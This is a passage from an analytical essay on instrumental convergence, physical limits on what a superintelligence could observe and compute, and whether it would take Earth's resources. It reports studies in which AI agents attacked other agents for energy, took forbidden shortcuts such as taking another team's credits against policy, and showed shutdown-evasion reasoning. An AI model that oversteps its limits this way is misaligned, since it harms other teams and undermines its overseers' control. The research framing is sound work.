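Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives nothing until some unknown step, after which it always gives 1, but there is an even chance that it never starts working. Rewards count for 10 percent less with each step of delay. At the start, there is a one-in-four chance that action 1 already works, and trying it once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never work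 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying and will never find out if action 1 later starts working.

A superintelligence that investigates to serve its other goals resembles this agent much more than the one in the theorem. It could lower the risk further by running dangerous experiments far away with expendable equipment. Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy for AIs that people build: a mentor, possibly a human, explores on the agent's behalf, and the agent needs the mentor less as it learns.

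An agent that wants only knowledge is harder to classify. Orseau and colleagues proved that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, but it can hardly avoid a trap that its experience gives no sign of. Two of the agents covered by the disaster theorem, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts using the same measure of information gain, and the guarantee requires them to keep exploring. So the danger comes from insisting on testing everything, which an agent can avoid while still seeking knowledge.

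### Observing as a stage of acting

Ahmed and Salow replace "look before you leap" with a principle that avoids their counterexamples: make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. This doesn't always require knowing the answer. Someone who bets by computer can program it to bet one way if a coin contains nickel and the other way if it doesn't, without ever finding out whether it does. A superintelligence could likewise send out probes that adapt to whatever they find without reporting home. For any agent with goals other than observing, then, an observation is useful because of the acts that depend on it, and such an agent would get nothing from its observations if it observed forever and never acted.

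Such an agent might still observe for a long time before taking some steps. Sending out probes commits it to very little, but taking apart an ecosystem it doesn't understand destroys information that might have been useful. A patient agent without rivals loses little by waiting, on Ord's figures, though rivals or a steep discount rate would shorten the study. The agent might look harmless during that time, but its restraint would be little evidence of what it would do afterward, because an agent that planned to use up the Earth would also have reason to examine it first.

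Wanting knowledge for its own sake wouldn't make a superintelligence only observe either, since experiments require action and instruments require materials. To observe instead of acting, it would also need a separate final goal of leaving what it studies undisturbed.

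## What physics allows it to observe, store and compute

To learn what is on the planets of another star, an agent can build a bigger telescope or send a probe. Physics affects that choice, and also limits how much the agent can compute with the matter it has and how well its distant parts can work together. Some of these limits favor spreading out and others favor staying compact.

### Seeing from a distance

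Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, so a telescope blurs together points that are too close to each other. To make out details of size x at a distance L, using light of wavelength λ, the agent needs a mirror of width

D = 1.22 λL/x

Take a planet 4.2 light-years away, roughly the distance of the nearest star, Proxima Centauri. That is 4.0 × 10^16 meters. To see details 1 kilometer across in green light, with a wavelength of 5 × 10^-7 meters, the agent needs

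D = 1.22 × (5 × 10^-7) × (4.0 × 10^16) / 1,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^7 meters

or about 24,000 kilometers, nearly twice the width of the Earth. Details 1 meter across would need a mirror about 17 times as wide as the Sun.

Most of that width can be empty space, because telescopes that stand far apart can combine their light. In *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, Turyshev (2025) calculates that mapping an Earth-sized planet 33 light-years away in a ten-by-ten grid of pixels would take either one mirror 162 kilometers wide or two telescopes 133 kilometers apart. But the gaps collect no light, and planets are faint. If Turyshev's figures for a twin of the Earth are scaled to a distance of 4.2 light-years, an array would need about 54 square kilometers of mirror to catch one photon a second from each square kilometer of the planet, which is very little for an agent with a Dyson swarm.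 To catch one photon a second from each square meter, the agent would need mirrors with a tenth of the Earth's surface area, and it would have to track their positions to within a fraction of a wavelength across millions of kilometers.

A probe that travelled to within about 20 million kilometers of the planet would need a lens only 1 centimeter wide to make the same ten-by-ten map as the 162-kilometer mirror. Turyshev doubts that people could do this soon, because a tiny probe passing at a fifth of the speed of light would have about ten minutes to take its pictures and could send back less than one bit a second. A probe that could stop and build its own transmitter, like those Armstrong and Sandberg describe, would avoid both problems.

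The Sun's gravity bends passing light and focuses it at distances more than 548 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (Turyshev, 2026) simulates a spacecraft with a 1-meter telescope in that region, observing an Earth-sized planet 98 light-years away. The planet's image there is 1.3 kilometers across. The craft measures the light at 16,384 points, spending half an hour on each (almost a year in total), and a computer then reconstructs a map with details of about 200 to 230 kilometers. The craft has to be directly across the Sun from its target, so studying another planetary system generally means sending another craft.

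An agent can make coarse maps of distant places without leaving home. If it wants more detail, the resolution limit gives it a reason to send instruments outward, but not to settle those places or use them up.

### Old light and disturbed particles

However large its telescope is, the agent only sees the past. Light from Proxima Centauri is more than four years old when it arrives, and light from the far side of the galaxy is more than 50,000 years old. A rival that began building on the far side 10,000 years ago would still be invisible from here. An observer sent there couldn't get information back any sooner than the light arrives, but it could act on what it sees without waiting for instructions. This gives the agent a reason to expand if it has to respond quickly to distant events, but not if it only wants to record them.

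Small things have a different problem. To locate a particle, the agent has to bounce something off it, and light with a shorter wavelength shows more detail but also kicks harder. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle gives the minimum trade-off between the uncertainty in a particle's position, Δx, and in its momentum, Δp:

Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2

The uncertainty principle limits how precisely an agent can know both a particle's position and its speed. If the agent measures an electron's position to within the width of an atom, the electron's speed becomes uncertain by at least 580 kilometers a second. For a one-gram pebble located just as precisely, the minimum uncertainty is less than 10^-21 meters a second. An agent could therefore watch cities or fleets without noticeably disturbing them, but it could never record the exact state of every particle in them. Expanding would not remove this limit, because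 the principle applies everywhere.

### The heat from erasing a bit

Once it has its observations, the agent has to process them. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, explains the reason in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). A bit that might have been 0 or 1 is always 0 after erasure, but the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules.

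At 300 K, about room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the background radiation that fills space, it takes at least 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, so a joule can erase 111 times as many bits.

Present hardware is far less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. NVIDIA advertises a 100-megawatt data center, built from 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips, that performs 7 × 10^20 eight-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10^12 per joule. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that each such operation has to erase about 10 bits. At room temperature, Landauer's limit would then allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about four million times the Rubin data center's figure.

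The factor depends heavily on the assumed 10 erasures per operation. With 1,000, it falls to about 40,000. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, warns that an arithmetic operation flips many bits inside a chip, so operations and bit erasures are not strictly comparable. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares individual switches instead and finds that modern ones release a thousand to a million times Landauer's minimum.

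Ordinary chips could not close the whole gap either. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), a switch needs about 100 kT of energy to work reliably, about 140 times Landauer's minimum, though neural networks could use less because they tolerate errors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that the present type of chip can become only about 200 times more efficient than it was in 2023.

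More efficient chips can replace expansion for a while. Sharma puts the average power use of all data centers in 2024 at 47 gigawatts. If chips became four million times more efficient, that power would support as much computing as today's chips could do with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But this gain happens only once, and afterward an agent that wants more computing has to find more energy or use it differently.

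Computing at a lower temperature would save energy but require a much larger radiating surface, because the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. To radiate the Sun's whole output at 300 K, an agent would need a sphere 1.7 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. At 30 K, it could erase ten times as many bits per joule, but the sphere would need 10,000 times the area and would extend well beyond Neptune. At one gram per square meter, the larger sphere would weigh more than the Earth.

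A computer can also avoid most erasures. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that it can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backward to its starting state, so that in principle it only has to erase its inputs, outputs and errors. This method, called reversible computing, requires more memory and has to run slowly to limit the energy lost to friction, so an agent that uses it needs less power but more hardware for the same speed. *On Eating the Sun* concludes that advanced computers would need mass far more than power, and that the Sun is therefore worth more to an agent as building material than as a source of power.

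### How much one kilogram can hold and do

Lloyd asked what a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter could do if it were limited only by physics. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another, which gives a maximum of

2E/(πħ) operations per second

If all of a one-kilogram computer's mass counts as energy (E = mc²), the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each then has less energy.

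Memory has its own ceiling. The Bekenstein bound says that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

or about 2.6 × 10^43 bits for each kilogram times each meter of radius. In practice this is far too generous, as Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, points out. Lloyd's estimate for the best memory in one liter is 11 powers of ten lower.

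| One kilogram of matter | Bits stored | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10^25 | 10^40 |
| Lloyd's one-liter computer | 2 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^50 |
| Bekenstein bound for a one-liter sphere | 1.6 × 10^42 | |
| Compressed into a black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^50 |

The one-liter computer is unlikely ever to be built. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd calculates that removing its errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. Even a kilogram of ordinary matter performing 10^40 operations per second would overheat unless its error rate were extremely low. If one operation in ten billion went wrong, erasing the errors at room temperature would produce about 3 gigawatts of heat.

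Ceilings this high help Hand's case that one star system is enough, though not for an agent that always wants more computing.

More hardware helps little with some problems. *Universal Limits on Intelligence* notes that in scheduling, planning and simulation, the number of possible solutions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A plan of n yes-or-no decisions has 2^n versions. If an agent checks every version, replacing an Earth-sized computer with a Sun-sized one, which has 330,000 times the mass, lets it handle only 18 more decisions. A hundred billion Suns would add another 37. Clever methods often avoid checking every version, and nobody has proved that these problems have no general shortcut. But an agent that wants more matter only to search through more possibilities would see its returns diminish very fast.

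### Signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so every signal takes time to arrive, and this delay matters more to a faster mind. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that physics allows minds at least tens of thousands of times faster than ours. The last column below shows how long each delay would feel to a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human.

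| Distance | One-way delay | How long it would feel |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway around the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Across a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance | 6.4 minutes | 45 days |
| To the nearest star | 4.2 years | 42,000 years |
| Across the galaxy | about 100,000 years | 1 billion years |

A mind that thinks at human speed could be spread over the whole Earth and still react about as quickly as a person. A much faster one has to be smaller, or divide its work so that its parts rarely need to communicate. Sandberg calculates that a solid ball of diamond can have a radius of about 9,800 kilometers, roughly 1.5 times the Earth's, before gravity crushes its center. Halving its density would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

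A system spread over several stars could be a single mind in the ordinary sense only if it thought extremely slowly. Otherwise it would be a set of separate minds exchanging outdated information. The signal delay between stars therefore limits expansion for an agent whose goal requires everything to be connected, such as one that wants all its knowledge in one place. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can accept the delay if it trusts its copies.

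### Forecasting instead of looking

Could an agent with so much computing power simply work out what will happen elsewhere? For some things it could. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without simulating each day in between. But many systems are chaotic, which means that tiny differences in their starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles in a time τ, then after a time t

error(t) = error(0) × 2^(t/τ)

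If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown 1,000-fold, it is good for about 20 days. Instruments a million times as precise would add only about 40 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. Planetary orbits are also chaotic over long periods. An error of 15 meters in the Earth's position today grows to about the distance to the Sun in roughly 100 million years. No instrument can eliminate these initial errors, because quantum uncertainty prevents the agent from measuring the starting state exactly.

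The agent could still forecast averages, as climate scientists do. It could also keep measuring and correcting, which often lets it steer a chaotic system that it can't predict far ahead. Both require continued observation, and steering also requires equipment at the site.

Other systems are hard to forecast even when their starting state is known exactly. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, and some patterns can run any computer program. A method that could always determine whether a pattern will die out could also determine whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to go through all of them. A superintelligence could go through the steps sooner on a faster machine,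 but it couldn't skip them. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* makes the same point about algorithms in general.

Running ahead of a physical system is especially difficult if every detail matters. In Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*, every physical system stores and processes information merely by existing. An exact simulation of the Earth would therefore need a computer with at least as many distinguishable states as the Earth has. An ordinary computer would need far more, because describing just 300 interacting two-state particles can take 2^300 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (A quantum computer would need only about as many particles as it simulates.)

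Agents rarely need every detail, and a model that leaves most of them out can run far faster than the world does. The agent then has to find out which details it can safely leave out, partly by comparing the model with the original. So simulation reduces the need to observe but doesn't always replace it. (How good a model of humans would have to be before an AI could do without them is a separate question.)

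This gives an agent some reason to leave a complicated system running if it wants to know what that system will do. If it only wants to avoid surprises, it has some reason to interfere with the system instead, just as someone who can't predict a river's floods can build a dam.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's formula suggests a reason for a superintelligence to wait a very long time before computing. The background radiation cools as space expands, so a joule will erase more bits later than it does now. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that the temperature will stop falling at about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, in 1.4 trillion years. Each joule would then power 10^30 times as much computing as it does today. The Earth's mass-energy could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could power now.

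They suggest that advanced civilizations may therefore be "aestivating", as some animals do when they sleep through a hot season. Such a civilization would first expand to secure its matter and then go quiet, which would explain why we see no one. It probably wouldn't wait for the lowest temperature, because in the coldest version of the plan, radiating away the heat from one erased bit takes about 10^17 years. They consider 10^-8 K more realistic. The universe should reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, and each joule would still allow several hundred million times more computation than it does now. This timeline assumes that dark energy stays constant, which is now less certain.

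*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) describes a more basic problem with the plan. The plan assumes that the heat from erasures has to go into the background radiation, but an agent could put it somewhere else. Suppose the agent has a hot object and a cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, the engine can power the erasures, and the cold object can absorb the disorder they produce. This works until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits the agent can erase depends on how much more disorder the objects can absorb, and waiting for the sky to cool doesn't increase that capacity.

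Waiting starts to pay only after the agent has used up all such differences within its own matter. Let r be the temperature of that matter divided by the temperature of the background. If the matter has a constant capacity for heat, the number of bits the agent can then erase is proportional to

r − 1 − ln r

This is 6.7 when the background is ten times colder than the matter and 94.4 when it is a hundred times colder. An agent that waits for the colder background can therefore erase 14 times as many bits as one that acts while the background is warmer and lets its matter cool. Even at this stage, the agent can instead trap some background radiation in an insulated box and use that as its cold object. It can repeat this as long as it can find matter to build boxes.

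Bennett and colleagues conclude that before an agent controls all the matter it can reach and has used it up, it has no reason to wait. The cooling of the universe gives it another reason to expand, since otherwise useless matter can still serve as a box. Their model is simple and leaves out some complications of the far future, but their objection to waiting now is convincing.

Both sides expect a patient agent to take control of matter early, so neither argument implies that it would stay at home. They disagree about whether it would then leave the matter idle. On Bennett and colleagues' account, it could start computing at once, as long as it didn't let heat escape into the sky. Stars constantly lose heat this way, so a patient agent would have some reason to put them out. It wouldn't need to hurry, because stars lose so little of their mass as light.

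## What current AI systems show about resource seeking and exploration

Language models now operate computers and carry out long tasks by themselves, so researchers can test whether they seek resources and information when these would help, and whether training makes this more likely. No current model has anything close to the near-absolute power for which Tarsney thinks convergence is most informative, but some of the theory also applies to weak agents.

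A model may be able to acquire resources but never do it, acquire them only when its task calls for it, or acquire them unprompted, when they would serve no task. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will acquire resources when their goals call for it, so it doesn't matter much to the theory whether models hoard things they have no use for.

There is little dispute that current AI models can acquire resources. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites tests in which models did so, and set up computing power, when researchers prompted them to. It is harder to establish what models do without such prompting.

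### Gathering energy on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of an artificial society. Agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from each energy source it reaches, and dies if it runs out. It can also share energy, kill other agents for their energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt includes these rules but no goal.

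The models gathered energy anyway. A GPT-4.1 agent alone on the grid had almost 3,000 units of energy after 200 steps. In another run, with many agents and two energy-rich patches, the GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped roaming once they had plenty of energy, while the GPT-4o agents kept roaming.

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 percent each, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials. Adding a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50 percent.

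Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original attacks may therefore have reflected a genuine survival instinct, but these numbers are weak evidence for that. The reported averages are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o made five attacks without the added sentence and one with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time even if the sentence had no effect. If the effect is real, the behavior looks more like a response to how the prompt describes the situation than a survival instinct, since one sentence stopped most of the attacks.

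The prompt also suggests the behavior. It mentions death and killing, and the form that agents fill in each turn has a line for an attack. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wording, such as "attack" without "kill", and saw similar behavior, but the form still listed attacking as an option. So although the agents were not assigned a goal, the rules made it fairly obvious what the game was about.

In a further experiment, the agents did have a task, to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the way was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. However, they advanced only about 7 steps on average in the poison version, compared with 13 or 14 in the safe one, which suggests that they died before reaching the treasure. If so, an agent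 that turned back could not have completed the task anyway, and its retreat is poor evidence that it valued survival over the task.

### Taking a shortcut at work

*Instrumental Choices* avoids many of these problems by giving models ordinary office work. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt doesn't mention. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of credits, and the model could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. Two others offer access to a restricted reserve of funds or to a privileged account for computing time. The remaining four concern things like shutdown and maintenance rules.

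Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models three times on each task in eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. Each version accounts for 210 runs:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| As baseline, but the model is told it is monitored | 6 |
| As baseline, but the rule is vague | 14 |
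| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential language added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions in which the rules permitted the shortcut. Models took it 17 times when it helped with the task and only once when it didn't. The version where it didn't help is also the closest thing here to a test of unprompted acquisition, which almost never occurred. Blocking the official route had the largest effect. Telling models that the stakes were higher had no effect.

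For example, when the official route could not cover a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A review of the logs confirmed that in 83 of the 86 cases the model had taken a shortcut to complete its task. In 69 of those 83, it had first opened the policy or another document that set out the limits, so ignorance of the rules explains few of the cases.

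The cases were concentrated in a few tasks and models, so this is not a general tendency to seek resources. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, but only one of them was about a budget, while the other two were about maintenance and shutdown. The remaining four tasks, including those about reserves and computing time, produced only 13. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. By the 3/N rule, which astronomers use for searches that find nothing, no cases in 168 runs is still compatible with a true rate of almost 2 percent. Repeated runs of the same few tasks are also weaker evidence than independent ones.

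Two simple measures made the shortcut less common in a small follow-up, which tested the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks with the official route again blocked. Without either measure, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

The results fit the claim that usefulness drives this behavior. They are much weaker evidence on whether agents with very different final goals would converge, because each model pursued the task its prompt assigned. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to have confirmed the convergence thesis. The 5.1 percent figure is also not a forecast for a superintelligence, which would have far more to gain and might have nobody to report a shortfall to.

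### Whether training makes it more common

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it might encourage any behaviour that helps to get them. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a new benchmark, InstrumentalEval. Its 76 tasks cover six themes, including evading shutdown, self-copying and deception, but none of the themes is specifically resource gathering. Another model judges whether each answer expresses instrumental reasoning of the kind being tested.

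*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these tasks to follow one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate worked answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally to solve problems in areas like mathematics and coding, with a reward whenever an automatic check confirmed its answer.

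Its rate of instrumental answers was 25.0 percent after the imitation stage and 38.2 percent after the preference stage. It peaked at 46.1 percent early in reinforcement learning and then fell to 11.8 percent by the end. The rate for a larger version of the model also fell, from 35.5 percent at the start to 22.4 percent at the end.

The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the peak. A second judge agreed with the first on 88 percent of the final model's answers but on only 55 percent at the peak, which is close to chance. But answers had a length limit, so if the later models reasoned at greater length, some may have reached it before saying anything the judge would count.

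Alparslan and colleagues used the same 76 tasks at every stage, so the suggestive wording of some prompts can't by itself explain the rise and fall. They also labeled each prompt by features such as whether it sounded harmful or presented humans as an obstacle, and these features explained only about 15 percent of the variation in scores. The model could still have become more or less sensitive to such wording during training.

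So reinforcement learning doesn't always make instrumental reasoning more common. But this model earned rewards for correct answers, which extra money or computing power would not have helped it produce. Training an agent to run a business, where acquiring resources helps it earn rewards, could have a different effect.

### Whether models are acting out stories

Language models learn from text full of accounts of machines that seize power and refuse to be switched off, so they may only be imitating those machines when they behave similarly. Masumori and Ikegami similarly attribute their agents' behavior to human writing, which is full of people competing for food and trying to stay alive.

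Every stage in the OLMo-3 study started from the same pretrained model, so exposure to stories about scheming AIs was roughly constant. That exposure therefore can't explain why the rate rose and then fell to a quarter of its peak, although later training may have changed how readily the model reproduces the stories. The study also scores what the model writes, so a vivid story about a scheming AI could count the same way as a real plan.

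*Instrumental Choices* best answers the objection that the models are role-playing. It gives the model no character to play and scores what happens to the files and accounts, not what the model writes about them. If the models were role-playing, existential language should have made them take the shortcut more often, but it didn't. Their reaction to whether the shortcut was useful is also easier to explain if they were trying to finish the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 transcripts in which a model clearly recognized or suspected a test, and in 10 of them it didn't take the shortcut. The study can't rule out that other models noticed without saying so, or that role-play is a deep feature of how these models work.

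The other team loses its credits even if the model is only imitating characters in its training text, but the cause matters for forecasting. If models take resources only through imitation, different training text might stop them, and we could infer little about an agent built in another way. If they do it because it works, we should expect the same from any capable planner that doesn't care enough about the rules. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts suggests that at least some of the behavior occurs because it works.

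### Learning an unfamiliar game

The best evidence on exploration comes from a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

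The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a capable human beginner takes h actions to complete a level and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores 1 percent, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

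When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two slightly later models, which also scored below 1 percent. The models often noticed what a key did but couldn't work out what it was for. They also mistook new games for ones they had read about, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second because it kept that idea.

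By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, or 70.3 percent, depending on the setup.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The setup can change which model scores highest. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 percent.

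Neither setup tells the model the rules of the games, so most of the gap seems to come from memory. In one game described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and its history condensed. A model that loses its reasoning for trying something may have to try it again. This fits the finding in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* that agents trained only for reward explore if they can remember.

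With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The games are much simpler than the real world, since they have fixed rules and a definite end, but the best models now explore them more efficiently than most people do.

They do so because the prompt at launch told them to win: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." A high score therefore shows that a model can explore and will when its task requires it, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would keep investigating a game it had already won. The GPT-4o agents came closer to unprompted exploration when they kept roaming the grid with plenty of energy, even though moving used twice as much energy as staying put. That could be a trace of curiosity as a final goal, or only a habit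 of choosing a move when the form has a field for one.

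## Whether it would leave the Earth alone

Language models took forbidden shortcuts most often when they had no permitted way to finish their task. A superintelligence that ran short of energy or material on Earth would have an obvious alternative, because nearly all the matter and energy within its reach is in space. Several writers conclude that it would get its resources there and leave humans alone.

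### The case for leaving

Tipler writes that humans and AIs have nothing to fight over, because humans are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He compares the Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where our species began and which almost all of us left. The software developer Zeljko Svedic made a similar argument in 2015, pointing out that machines need neither air nor water.

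The comparison with the Rift Valley counts against Tipler's argument. Some people left and spread to other continents, but millions still live in the valley, so humans added new land without giving up the old. Tipler also suggests that AIs might take the Moon and Mars apart. He thinks we would be safe mainly because violence declines as science advances, but an AI could take over land without violence, for example by covering Kansas with solar panels.

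Kornetzke (2026) argues more carefully, in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, that even an autonomous AI that has goals in conflict with ours and regards us as a threat could negotiate, deter us or make itself impossible to control. If the Earth itself became the problem, it could leave. Kornetzke asks why it would take "unbounded risk" by fighting eight billion people over one inhabited planet when nearly everywhere else is empty. He adds that anyone who imagines an AI with the technology to defeat every government should also imagine it having the technology to get what it wants elsewhere, perhaps through physics that nobody has discovered yet.

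That last point is fair, but better technology makes it easier both to leave the Earth and to take it. The argument about risk is stronger because it gives the AI a reason to avoid the Earth, not just to go elsewhere as well.

### Regions and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model partly to answer Tipler. It divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state, and humans live in one of them. At every step the agent acts in each region, and the resources it allocates there determine what it can do. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include technology, such as a machine that turns ore into metal. The model can represent space travel by preventing the agent from affecting a distant region until it has used the resources the trip requires.

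The agent's utility is a sum over regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the state in which region i ends up. The agent picks the strategy that makes this total as high as possible. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region, so anything it does there is only a way to get resources for use elsewhere.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that gives back whatever resources it borrows and yields something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later give it back. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires every step to give back what it used. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the plan doesn't need.

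They prove three theorems:

- Theorem 1: Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best strategies. Then at least one best strategy gathers resources in that region.
- Theorem 2: Let u be the most the agent can achieve elsewhere without resources from that region. If a cheap lunch there would supply a plan worth more than u, then every best strategy gathers resources there.
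- Theorem 3: Now suppose that the agent does care about the region, and that the region's state can change its utility by at most Δ. If the cheap lunch would supply a plan worth more than u + Δ, every best strategy still gathers resources there.

The proof of Theorem 1 starts with a best strategy that gathers nothing in the region and adds the cheap lunch to it. This doesn't interfere with anything the agent wants elsewhere, and the agent doesn't care what happens in the region, so the new strategy is just as good as the old one. Theorem 1 therefore shows only that the agent loses nothing by taking the region's resources. Theorem 2 shows that it will take them if the extra resources are useful.

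Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the theorems will seem trivial to people who already find the idea intuitive. The conclusions are also weaker than they may sound, because an agent "gathers resources" in a region if it takes even one action that brings in something new. Taking a single useful pebble would count. To show that the agent would strip the planet, one would also have to show that each further load is worth taking.

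### Four bits each

Their example, the Bit Universe, adds that step. Each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or X, where X means burned out. Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. The agent can spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the agent's own region is 0000 and the human region also has four unburned bits, which the agent doesn't care about. If it leaves the human bits alone, it has to burn two of its own zeros to flip the other two to 1s. If it burns all four human bits, it can flip all four of its own.

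| Human bits burned | 1s in the agent's region at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

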